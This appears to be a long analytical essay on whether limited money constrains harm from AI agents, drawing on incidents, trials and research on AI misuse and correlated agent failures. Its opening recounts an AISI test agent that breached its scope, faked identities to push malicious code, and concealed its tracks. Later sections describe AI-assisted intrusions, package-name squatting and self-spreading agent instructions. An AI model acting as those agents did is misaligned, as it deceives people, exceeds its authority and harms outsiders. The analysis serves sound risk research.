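In July 2026 an agent in an AISI test tried to get this kind of approval by deception. AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks to see whether they could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them access to the open internet. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions outside the test, many of them aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

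In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

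The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. According to a passage from AISI's technical report that Willison quotes, it is also uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that the people were real.

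The refusal shows that inventing supporters does not automatically produce trust, because an attentive reviewer can still judge the code on its merits. But this was one maintainer's decision, and AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". If reviewers approved 2% of such changes, an agent that tried 35 projects would have about an even chance of at least one success, and cheap tokens make that many attempts affordable.

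The agent also moved quickly, since all of this happened within four days. A human attacker had more success with a slower approach to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Under the name Jia Tan, the attacker contributed useful work for more than two years and became a maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, urged the original maintainer to accept help. In 2024 an engineer discovered that Jia Tan had hidden a back door in the software. An agent that a hobbyist left running for two years could in principle build a record in the same way, and it would need time more than money.

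Some of the accounts that AISI's agents acquired remained usable after the run ended. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did so. AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agents left behind.

### A company for the agent

Arbel and colleagues would give AI agents a legal identity, so that they don't have to borrow or fake one. They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would name its human owners.

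An A-corp would act through a digital key, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it was validly signed with that key. The AI in charge could give other agents limited permissions, such as inspecting network settings without changing them or making purchases of up to $100. A shop or bank could check the signature and its limits against the register in well under a second, without having to identify which agent, or which copy of it, was asking.

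The main advantage of an A-corp is accountability. At present, a victim may be unable to tell which of dozens of short-lived agents caused the harm, or whose they were. With an A-corp, the victim could sue the company and trace it to its owners. The owners would normally lose no more than their stake, but courts could make them pay personally if, for example, they had used the company to hide fraud or underfunded it.

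Arbel and colleagues also think that depending on the company's resources would discipline the AIs that run it. An AI needs resources to pursue any goal, and computing power just to run. If the company had to pay damages, its AIs would have less to pursue their goals with, so they would have a reason to obey the law whether or not they cared about it. They would also share the key only with agents whose aims matched theirs, because an agent with other aims could spend everything. Companies that shared it with the wrong agents would run out of money. An AI that copied itself to escape its owners would lose access to the company's assets, and sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue.

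The resource argument treats an agent's lack of resources as the safeguard, whereas the A-corp proposal relies on the agent having something to lose. Shavell's reasoning about people who cannot pay applies to A-corps too. Suppose that breaking a rule would gain an A-corp $2,000 and do $100,000 of damage, with a 10% chance that a court makes the company pay. If the company owns $500, its expected loss is $50, so the threat of having to pay does not deter it. It would have to own more than $20,000 for the expected loss to exceed the gain. The threat is therefore weakest for the small companies that hobbyists would set up, and strengthening it means giving the agents more resources. The proposal also assumes that an AI will weigh future losses sensibly, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were poor at judging what they stood to gain.

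An A-corp could also build its own reputation and sign long contracts in its own name. A hobbyist's lack of a trading record would matter less once his agent's company had one. The owner could still take out the money and close the company, so it would not be fully independent. But a careless owner might not be watching, and an owner whose company was profitable would have little wish to close it.

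Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that an AI might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave. They reply that misaligned AIs would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for them to do so where courts can see and confiscate what they hold. They add that an orderly way to gain resources would make rebellion less attractive. This reply is plausible while courts are much stronger than the companies, but less so if the companies become rich enough to resist or influence the courts.

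In many American states, a hobbyist can already form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it, and some legal scholars argue that existing law allows software to control such a company. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations that govern themselves by algorithm. An A-corp with named owners would be an improvement on an anonymous company of this sort.

The system's weakness is that it depends on agents using it. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption will not be enough, so they want the law eventually to require agents that deal with the public to register, and businesses to check. People acting for themselves would face no new checks. An agent that passed for a person, as Mythos 5 tried to do on GitHub, would avoid the system unless somebody caught it.

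## Whether small actors lack money or competence

The resource argument assumes that small actors do little harm because they cannot afford to do more. But a poor person may also lack the skill, or access to the materials, machines or accounts he would need. If lack of skill held him back, an AI model that supplies the skill for a few dollars could make him dangerous while he is still poor.

### The scarcest input

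Let *m*, *c* and *a* be an actor's money, competence and access, each measured as a share of what a particular act needs, up to a maximum of 1. A simple model of what he can achieve is:

**how far the actor gets = min(*m*, *c*, *a*)**

Suppose a small actor has 0.8 of the money, 0.1 of the competence and 0.9 of the access he needs. He gets only 0.1 of the way. Competence is his binding constraint, the input that limits him, so more money or access would not help. If an AI model raises his competence to 0.7, he gets 0.7 of the way with the same money and access. If a better model raises it to 1, money becomes the binding constraint and he stops at 0.8.

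The resource argument holds when an actor is shorter of money than of competence or access. If he has 5% of the money he needs, 10% of the competence and 90% of the access, he gets 5% of the way, and better AI would not get him any further.

How much a small actor is limited by money and how much by competence depends on the act as well as the actor. A penniless student has all the money he needs for an act that costs nothing, but almost none of the money he would need to build a reactor.

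For many acts, getting 0.7 of the way achieves nothing, so the model's result is better read as a measure of how close the actor comes. The model also leaves out that a rich actor can buy competence by hiring experts. This is harder for a criminal, since experts may refuse or go to the police. AI makes competence much cheaper to buy, at least for the tasks it can do.

### A cult with a billion dollars

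Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga studio and later tried to bring about the apocalypse, had plenty of money. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites Japanese government estimates that put the cult's assets at over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Followers handed over their savings and homes, and the cult also ran noodle shops, sold computers and charged $20 for a small bottle of its leader's bathwater. Its members included graduates in medicine, biochemistry and genetic engineering.

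In the early 1990s the Aum Shinrikyo cult set out to make biological weapons. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls this the most extensive known biological weapons programme by a non-state group. It was expensive and seems to have harmed nobody. The man in charge had done doctoral work in virology but lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, meaning skills that people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down.

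The cult's chemical weapons did work. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed cult members, said the difference was that biology takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can follow a recipe in chemistry. The cult's chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and the cult could buy the materials and equipment it needed on the open market.

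The same organisation, with the same money, failed at one kind of weapon and succeeded at another, so a lack of money did not cause the failure. But the comparison does not show that competence alone made the difference, because the chemical materials were also easier to get.

Bleek thinks the biological programme would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. It appears never to have obtained a dangerous strain of either organism it worked on, and if it had, it would probably have struggled at each later stage. In the model, such an actor might have 1 for money, 0.1 for competence and 0.2 for access. An AI adviser that raised competence to 0.7 would get the actor only to 0.2, the limit set by access.

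Some of the cult's incompetence had little to do with science. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara, and shelved the weapons programmes several times for fear of the police. One member fell into a vat of supposed botulinum toxin and showed no signs of illness, yet the cult kept trying to use it. Better advice may not help people who ignore evidence that their weapon is harmless.

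Bleek warns against generalising from one very strange case, and a later group might be more competent. Aum was also large. A hobbyist without its money or its scientists would be further from building a biological weapon than Aum was, and either one alone would not be enough.

### Cheap computer crimes

In May 2000 Onel de Guzman, who had dropped out of a computer college in Manila, released the ILOVEYOU worm. It arrived as an email attachment and, once opened, sent itself to the contacts in the victim's address book. It infected tens of millions of Windows computers. De Guzman believed that internet access was a human right, and he wrote the worm partly to steal other people's dial-up passwords so that he could get online without paying.

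De Guzman could at least program. Nine months later Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman, made a similar worm in a few hours using a toolkit that an Argentine programmer had written. De Wit disguised the worm as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Estimates of the number of infected computers ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions, and some businesses shut down their email as a precaution. The worm did not destroy data. De Wit denied meaning to cause damage, but a Dutch court did not believe him and sentenced him to 150 hours of community service.

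Both worms spread mostly through their victims' own computers and contacts, so spreading them took almost no money. De Wit was limited by a lack of competence, which the toolkit made up for. AI can now make up for a lack of competence in many more kinds of task.

These two worms are famous because they spread. Other people had the same toolkit and caused no comparable trouble, so the cases show that a small actor can do widespread harm cheaply, but not how often one will. Both worms also spread when defences were weak, and a worm that simple would not get as far today.

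### Criminals who use AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes three groups of criminals who each used the company's Claude models to solve a different problem.

Lack of skill limited one seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This person had only basic coding skills and, in Anthropic's view, could not have built the main parts of the software without Claude. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 per package on internet forums, which is two to six months of the hobbyist's $200 monthly budget. Anthropic does not say how many people bought the ransomware or whether anyone used it successfully.

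For years North Korea has placed workers in remote jobs at American companies under false identities, to earn money for the government despite sanctions. These workers used to need years of specialised training, which limited how many the regime could send. Anthropic says that, with the help of AI, people who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English were now passing technical interviews and keeping their jobs. North Korea is a government rather than a small principal, but the case is a clear example of AI removing a binding constraint other than money.

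The third criminal already had the skill. Anthropic calls this person "sophisticated" and says they used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Work like this would otherwise have taken a team, so AI made up for a lack of money to pay wages, not a lack of competence. This also counts against the resource argument, because a skilled person working alone no longer needs a large organisation's payroll.

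Anthropic chose these cases because they were striking, and it does not know what the same people would have done without Claude. It has a commercial interest in showing that it catches criminals, but also in not appearing to supply them. A later, broader analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in "orchestration", or how well they organise the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. Orchestration is also a skill, so competence may still matter, but in a form that takes less time to learn than programming. The analysis includes only people whom Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than the rest.

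### Six hundred firewalls

The best documented case of a small actor using AI comes from AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard a network's connection to the internet, in more than 55 countries. The attacker got in through control pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second check at login, and did not use any flaw in the firewalls.

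AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. At least two commercial AI services wrote the attacker's programs, planned the attacks and suggested what to do next. AWS believes attacks on this scale would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. In several organisations the attacker took complete databases of login credentials and targeted the backup systems, which is often a step towards ransomware. AWS does not report that any ransomware followed.

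When the attacker met a well-defended network, the attack usually failed, and the attacker moved on to an easier target. The AI services supplied technically correct instructions, but the attacker could not adapt them when conditions differed from the plan. The attacker recorded repeated failures in notes, and described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected".

In the model, competence is a share of what each target requires, so AI raised this actor's competence to near 1 for badly defended networks and left it low for well-defended ones. The resource argument would have correctly predicted that the attacker would fail against the well-defended networks, but for the wrong reason, since nothing in AWS's account suggests that spending more on AI would have got the attacker in.

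AWS learnt so much because the attacker left plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could read. A more competent attacker would have left less behind, so clumsy criminals are probably overrepresented in the public record. AWS also doesn't know how many firewalls the same person would have broken into without AI. Guessing weak passwords is an old method, and existing tools automate much of it.

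The human was the weak point in this attack. A careless hobbyist's agent would not have that weakness if it worked alone, because it would rely on its own competence rather than its principal's. OpenAI's agents adapted well enough when they broke into Hugging Face, although they were stronger than the models this attacker could have bought and had far more computing power.

### The cost of each attempt

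In a project with Anthropic's fellowship programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured what attacks cost by having AI agents attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Anyone can read the contracts' code, and an attacker can often turn a flaw directly into money, so the researchers could put a monetary value on each successful attack. They worked only in simulations and took no real funds.

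The researchers first tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Between them, the models found working attacks on 207. Some models might have read about the thefts during training, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models found attacks on 19 of these, about 56%, and took up to $4.6 million in simulation. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

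The attempts that matter most for a small actor were on contracts with no known flaws. In October 2025 the researchers ran two agents on 2,849 recently created contracts, each with at least $1,000 in it. Both agents found the same two unknown flaws, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5's costs and returns were:

| | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1.22 |
| Cost of all 2,849 attempts | $3,476 |
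| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average takings per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

At $1.22 an attempt, the hobbyist could check about 164 contracts a month. If he picked them at random, he would have an 11% chance of including at least one of the two flawed ones. He would need more than 17 months to check every contract. On average, he would have taken about $213 for every $200 he spent. His small budget therefore did not prevent the attack, but it did make the income slow and unreliable.

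Each agent in the simulation began with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, a sum that no hobbyist has, so the results do not show what an attacker without capital could take. On the other hand, the researchers tried almost every contract that passed some simple filters, and an attacker who could guess which contracts were more likely to have flaws would waste fewer attempts.

The researchers expect costs to fall. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens used in a successful attack fell by about 70%. If the cost of every attempt fell as much, each flaw would cost about $520 to find and bring in a profit of more than $1,300. That profit assumes the flaws would still be there. Four days after the agents found one flaw, a real attacker independently found it and took about $1,000. As with the vending machines, competition would shrink the profits, and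 owners could run the same agents to find flaws before putting their contracts into use.

Unlike the programs in the study, most software does not hold cash, so a break-in pays only if the attacker can sell what he finds or extort the victim. Its code may also be private. The $1.22 is the cost of examining one small, public program in late 2025, and attacking a company could cost far more.

### Novices in a laboratory

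Laboratory biology requires physical work, unlike breaking into a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, the participants came to a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, without a human teacher, on five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

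The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that AI would double the success rate, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had expected something similar.

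| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The groups differed by one person, which could easily be due to chance. AI may have helped with individual tasks. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy for several generations, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others got that far.

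Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the central tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

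Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Danzig's point about hands-on feel. The AI group's belief that the models were helping them fell between weeks two and eight, while the other group's belief that AI would have helped them rose. But tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than expected in the cell culture task, which more than half of the people without AI managed after weeks of practice.

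The trial tests only the competence part of the model. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants needed no money. They also simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to put the steps together. A novice at home would be worse off in all these respects. But a novice in late 2026 would have better models than the participants did and more practice using them, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. There seems to be no published trial of this kind with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate.

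### Which constraint binds where

Small actors attempting simple break-ins and fraud against poorly defended victims mostly lacked competence, or the labour of competent people. AI now supplies enough of both. An attacker's small budget does little to protect these victims, since the ransomware seller, the firewall attacker and the workers posing as Americans all used commercial AI services. The argument that an agent's reach is limited by its user's resources fails most clearly here, although the evidence comes from cases that companies investigated, with no comparison group.

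Unskilled people using ordinary AI have so far failed to break into well-defended computer systems. The most capable models might change that, and OpenAI already restricts what most customers can do with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. The main limit on a small actor is therefore more likely to be access to the right model, or how carefully its targets are defended, than the price of tokens.

In biology, several constraints apply at once. Aum failed despite having money and some expertise, and the novices mostly failed despite having a laboratory and AI. Physical labor, materials and a place to work seem to matter more than information. An AI agent can't do physical work, so a careless hobbyist's agent would have to persuade or pay someone to do it. The resource argument's conclusion seems most likely to hold here, though a small budget is only a minor part of the reason.

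There is too little evidence to judge the case of chemical weapons. Aum's success suggests that a trained chemist with ordinary supplies was enough. It is unclear how much of that training AI could replace. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would show this, but running one would itself be dangerous.

### Defences further down the line

Under the minimum rule, defenders need to keep only one of the three inputs low. If access stays at 0.1, the actor gets no further than 0.1 however much AI raises his competence. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar idea in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argue that governments should put less effort into keeping strong models out of circulation and more into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

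They say that controlling the models depends on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent, and other developers can match the best models within months. To maintain the barrier, a government would have to restrict freely downloadable models, then paid access to capable ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. If someone found a cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail, and the damage would be worse because other defences were lacking.

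Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes mostly from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws far faster than people can. Nobody banned these tools, and defenders have benefited more from them because they know their own systems and can search those systems more deeply. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk from AI, and that restricting the strongest models might help for a while.

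In biology, they would act on the steps that come after someone has the information. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers better, governments could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could try to get round the controls and report the gaps. Governments can guard two of the obstacles they name, materials and equipment, but cannot guard tacit skill in the same way. If AI or a robot ever supplied that skill, prevention would have to depend on controlling materials and equipment.

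Access is also harder to keep low for a whole society than for one target, because an attacker can choose the easiest victim. Suppose that 990 of a thousand firms reduce an attacker's access to 0.1 and the other ten leave it at 0.9. With money and competence at 0.9, the attacker gets 0.9 of the way against those ten, and the care taken by the 990 does not help the ten. The firewall attacker worked this way, moving on whenever a network proved hard.

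Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American federal government has done little of this so far, partly because restricting a few AI companies is simpler. They also note that an attacker, unlike a business, does not have to reorganise before using a new model. He can start on the day it is released, while a small hospital may wait months for someone to check its passwords.

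## Many small users of the same model

The resource argument applies to one principal at a time, but there are a great many small principals. If 100,000 hobbyists each spend $200 a month on agents, together they spend $20 million a month, enough for nearly 1.7 million completed tasks at $12 each. Small principals might therefore do serious harm through their numbers, and also because many of their agents are copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice or the same mistake.

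### Small harms that add up

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) expects companies to have procedures that stop any single AI failure from costing billions. But he finds it entirely plausible that AI mistakes could do a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. Among 300 million people, that is about $3.33 each. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, or even work out that an AI agent had caused the loss. Liability would therefore fail even if the person responsible could afford to pay.

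Small frauds and abusive messages add up in this way, but some harms do not. A group of 100,000 people with no laboratory and no dangerous strain is no closer to a biological weapon than one of them is. A larger group is, however, more likely to include someone who has both.

### Failures on the same day

Suppose that *N* agents are at work and that each has a probability *p* of doing something harmful on any given day. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if one agent's failure makes another's no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is *Np* whatever the value of *r*, but the spread around that number depends on it:

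**variance of the number of failures = *Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)**

To get this, add up the agents' own variances, which are *p*(1 − *p*) each, and then add *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily number typically strays from its average. With 100,000 agents and *p* = 0.001, the results are:

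| Correlation (*r*) | Expected failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 316 |
| 1 | 100 | 3,161 |

If 100,000 agents each fail about one day in a thousand, even a correlation of 0.01 between them means that once one agent has failed, any other is 11 times as likely as usual to fail on the same day. One pattern that fits is ten days without a failure followed by a day with about 1,100. Another is 90 failures on an ordinary day and 10,000 on one day in a thousand. The standard deviation of daily failures is almost the same in both. People could learn to expect the bad days in the first pattern, but in the second they might go nearly three years without seeing one.

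A team that can clean up after 200 failures a day would almost never fall behind if the agents failed independently. Under the first pattern, it would fall far behind every eleventh day, although the average number of failures is the same.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same relationship to the average behaviour of a group, and shows that adding agents cannot reduce the variance of that average below a certain level. With a million agents and *r* = 0.01, about 1,000 would fail on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 3,160.

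Correlation can also make a disaster less likely. Suppose each of the 100,000 agents has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a failure that is enough to cause a disaster by itself. If the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 9.5%. If they all fail or none do, the chance is one in a million, but all 100,000 would fail at once. Correlation is most dangerous when the damage depends on many agents failing together, such as when they overload a service or all sell the same shares.

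### How alike the models are

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one shared system "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even when the shared system does not fail. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, one after the other, from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's evaluators. Under fairly mild conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the runner-up from a ranking with the same errors,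 whereas its own evaluators would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

Raghavan has since become more relaxed about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that several common objections to it fail. A shared hiring algorithm, for example, does not leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. They accept that a varied set of algorithms uses more information than one algorithm of equal quality, but reply that a single system could combine them all, if that proved practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. These findings apply poorly to accidents, because the number of accidents is not fixed in the way the number of jobs is.

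Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

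Later studies point the same way:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other work with other questions, so the comparison is rough.
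- Ross and colleagues had seven models make trading decisions in 64 invented situations. The more capable the two models in a pair, the more alike they behaved once the researchers had allowed for their response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, though with only 21 pairs the study could easily have missed a small one.

None of these numbers is the formula's *r*. The researchers gave every model the same question, whereas one hobbyist's agent may be sorting photographs while another books a train. Agreement on wrong answers also does not show how often both models are wrong. For agents on unrelated jobs, *r* is probably close to zero on most days. It would rise when many of them met the same problem, such as a faulty update or a false news story.

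Ross and colleagues simulated the case of the false story by filling a market with copies of one model and traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, prices followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every copy the same eight comments claiming that the true value was 25–30% lower than it appeared. When only models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, worse than chance. The comments were closer to a deliberate attack than to ordinary bad news, since they included instructions on which estimate to trade on.

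### How few companies supply them

Small principals can share a model only if they buy from the same few companies, and they mostly do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies about 60% of the computing that agents run on. Nudge Security, as reported by Help Net Security, found OpenAI products in 96.9% of the organisations it observes and Anthropic products in 94.5%, so at least 91% have both.

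Trout and colleagues say that most companies that build applications on these models keep a second provider ready, and that each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways. This gives some protection. A second provider is a good defence against an outage but a weaker one against a model's error, because the replacement may well make the same mistake.

### Cases in which many agents went wrong together

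In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, to be more agreeable. Many users found that it flattered them and went along with their delusions, and a week later OpenAI withdrew the change. One decision by a developer thus changed a model's behaviour for a huge number of unconnected people, although GPT-4o was mainly talking to them and not acting for them.

Coding agents install ready-made code, called packages, by name, and the models they run on sometimes invent names that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for agents to install whatever he puts there. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that the leading models of 2026 invent package names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. It also found that people do register the invented names, and that at least one of the packages registered this way contained malicious software.

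The attack works because a model tends to invent the same names repeatedly, and other models invent them too. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied invented names for skills, which are files of instructions that teach an agent a task. A model repeated some names in up to 7.8 of 10 attempts, and models from different companies independently invented the same ones. Someone who registered the 500 most common names would have covered 57% of the cases in one of the experiments. *Slopsquatting* (2026), a blog post by the programmer Daniel Vaughan, reports second-hand that all five models in a May 2026 study invented the same 127 package names.

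An invented package name has also spread in practice. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding the name of a package, react-codeshift, that nobody had published. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages while writing a batch of 47 agent skills. By January 2026 the name was in 237 projects on GitHub. Eriksen registered it before an attacker could, and according to his employer, the security company Aikido, agents went on downloading his empty package a couple of times a day. The name spread mainly because people copied the skill files from project to project without checking them, not because many agents ran the same model. Agents running on any model could have followed those files.

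Human attackers have used shared skills on a larger scale. In February 2026 a researcher found 386 malicious skills in ClawHub, the library of add-ons for OpenClaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. One account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. Many of the victims were probably small users, since the skills posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency, but the skills persuaded the user, not the agent, to run harmful commands. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, though it has an interest in reporting a large number.

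In most of these cases, the victims shared a library of skills or a copied file, so a different mix of models would not have protected them. Trout and colleagues also list weaknesses that could affect nearly all agents at once, including flaws in the software that connects agents to tools. As of July 2026, researchers had only demonstrated such attacks, and none had caused a major loss.

### Moltbook

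Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, seemed to be a much stranger example of agents behaving alike though their users were unconnected. Within days of its opening on 28 January 2026, agents there had founded a religion about crustaceans, published manifestos against humanity and claimed to have a secret language.

People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this to estimate which accounts were autonomous. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably prompting them. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

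There were also far fewer independent users than agents. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, or about 88 each. Four accounts, probably controlled by one person, wrote 32% of the comments in the early period, nearly all on a single day. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports that the network left its database open for a time, including keys that let anyone post as any agent without having one of their own.

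Li's percentages are less certain than they look, because a person can prompt an agent at regular times and an autonomous agent can post irregularly. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown that reset every agent's login, and says human-directed agents came back first because their owners had to reconnect them. But Li also attributes a burst of regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents not needing to be reconnected, which contradicts the first explanation.

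Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts on Moltbook used "my human" or a similar phrase for an agent's owner. This habit seems to come from the agents' sameness rather than a shared culture. In its instruction file, Moltbook suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Thousands of agents read the file and responded in much the same way, without needing to agree among themselves.

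### Acting alike and acting together

Agents that have the same flaw or read the same file can fail together without knowing that the others exist. To coordinate, however, they need a way to communicate and a common aim. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had an improvised message board and were all trying to pass the same test.

Moltbook gave agents a way to communicate, but there is little sign that they used it to plan anything. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. Most comments received no reply. Agents acting for small principals also usually lack a common aim, because each is working on its own principal's tasks.

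An attacker could spread a single aim through many agents that belong to strangers. Researchers have built malicious instructions that an agent carries out and then passes on to other agents. Li cites a study that found hidden instructions of some kind in 2.6% of Moltbook's content, but self-spreading instructions have so far appeared only in demonstrations.

Copies of one model might also need less communication than people do to coordinate. If a model invents the same name nearly eight times in ten, its copies could in principle find one another by looking under that name, just as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Nobody has reported agents doing this.

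Agents can also do harm by interacting without a common aim. Trout and colleagues borrow a classification that lists miscoordination and conflict alongside collusion, and compare the danger to that of trading programs that trigger one another's trades and cause a sudden crash. They guess that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full-time, which suggests that the lack of known disasters is weak evidence about what much larger populations of agents would do.

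### A fault with one owner

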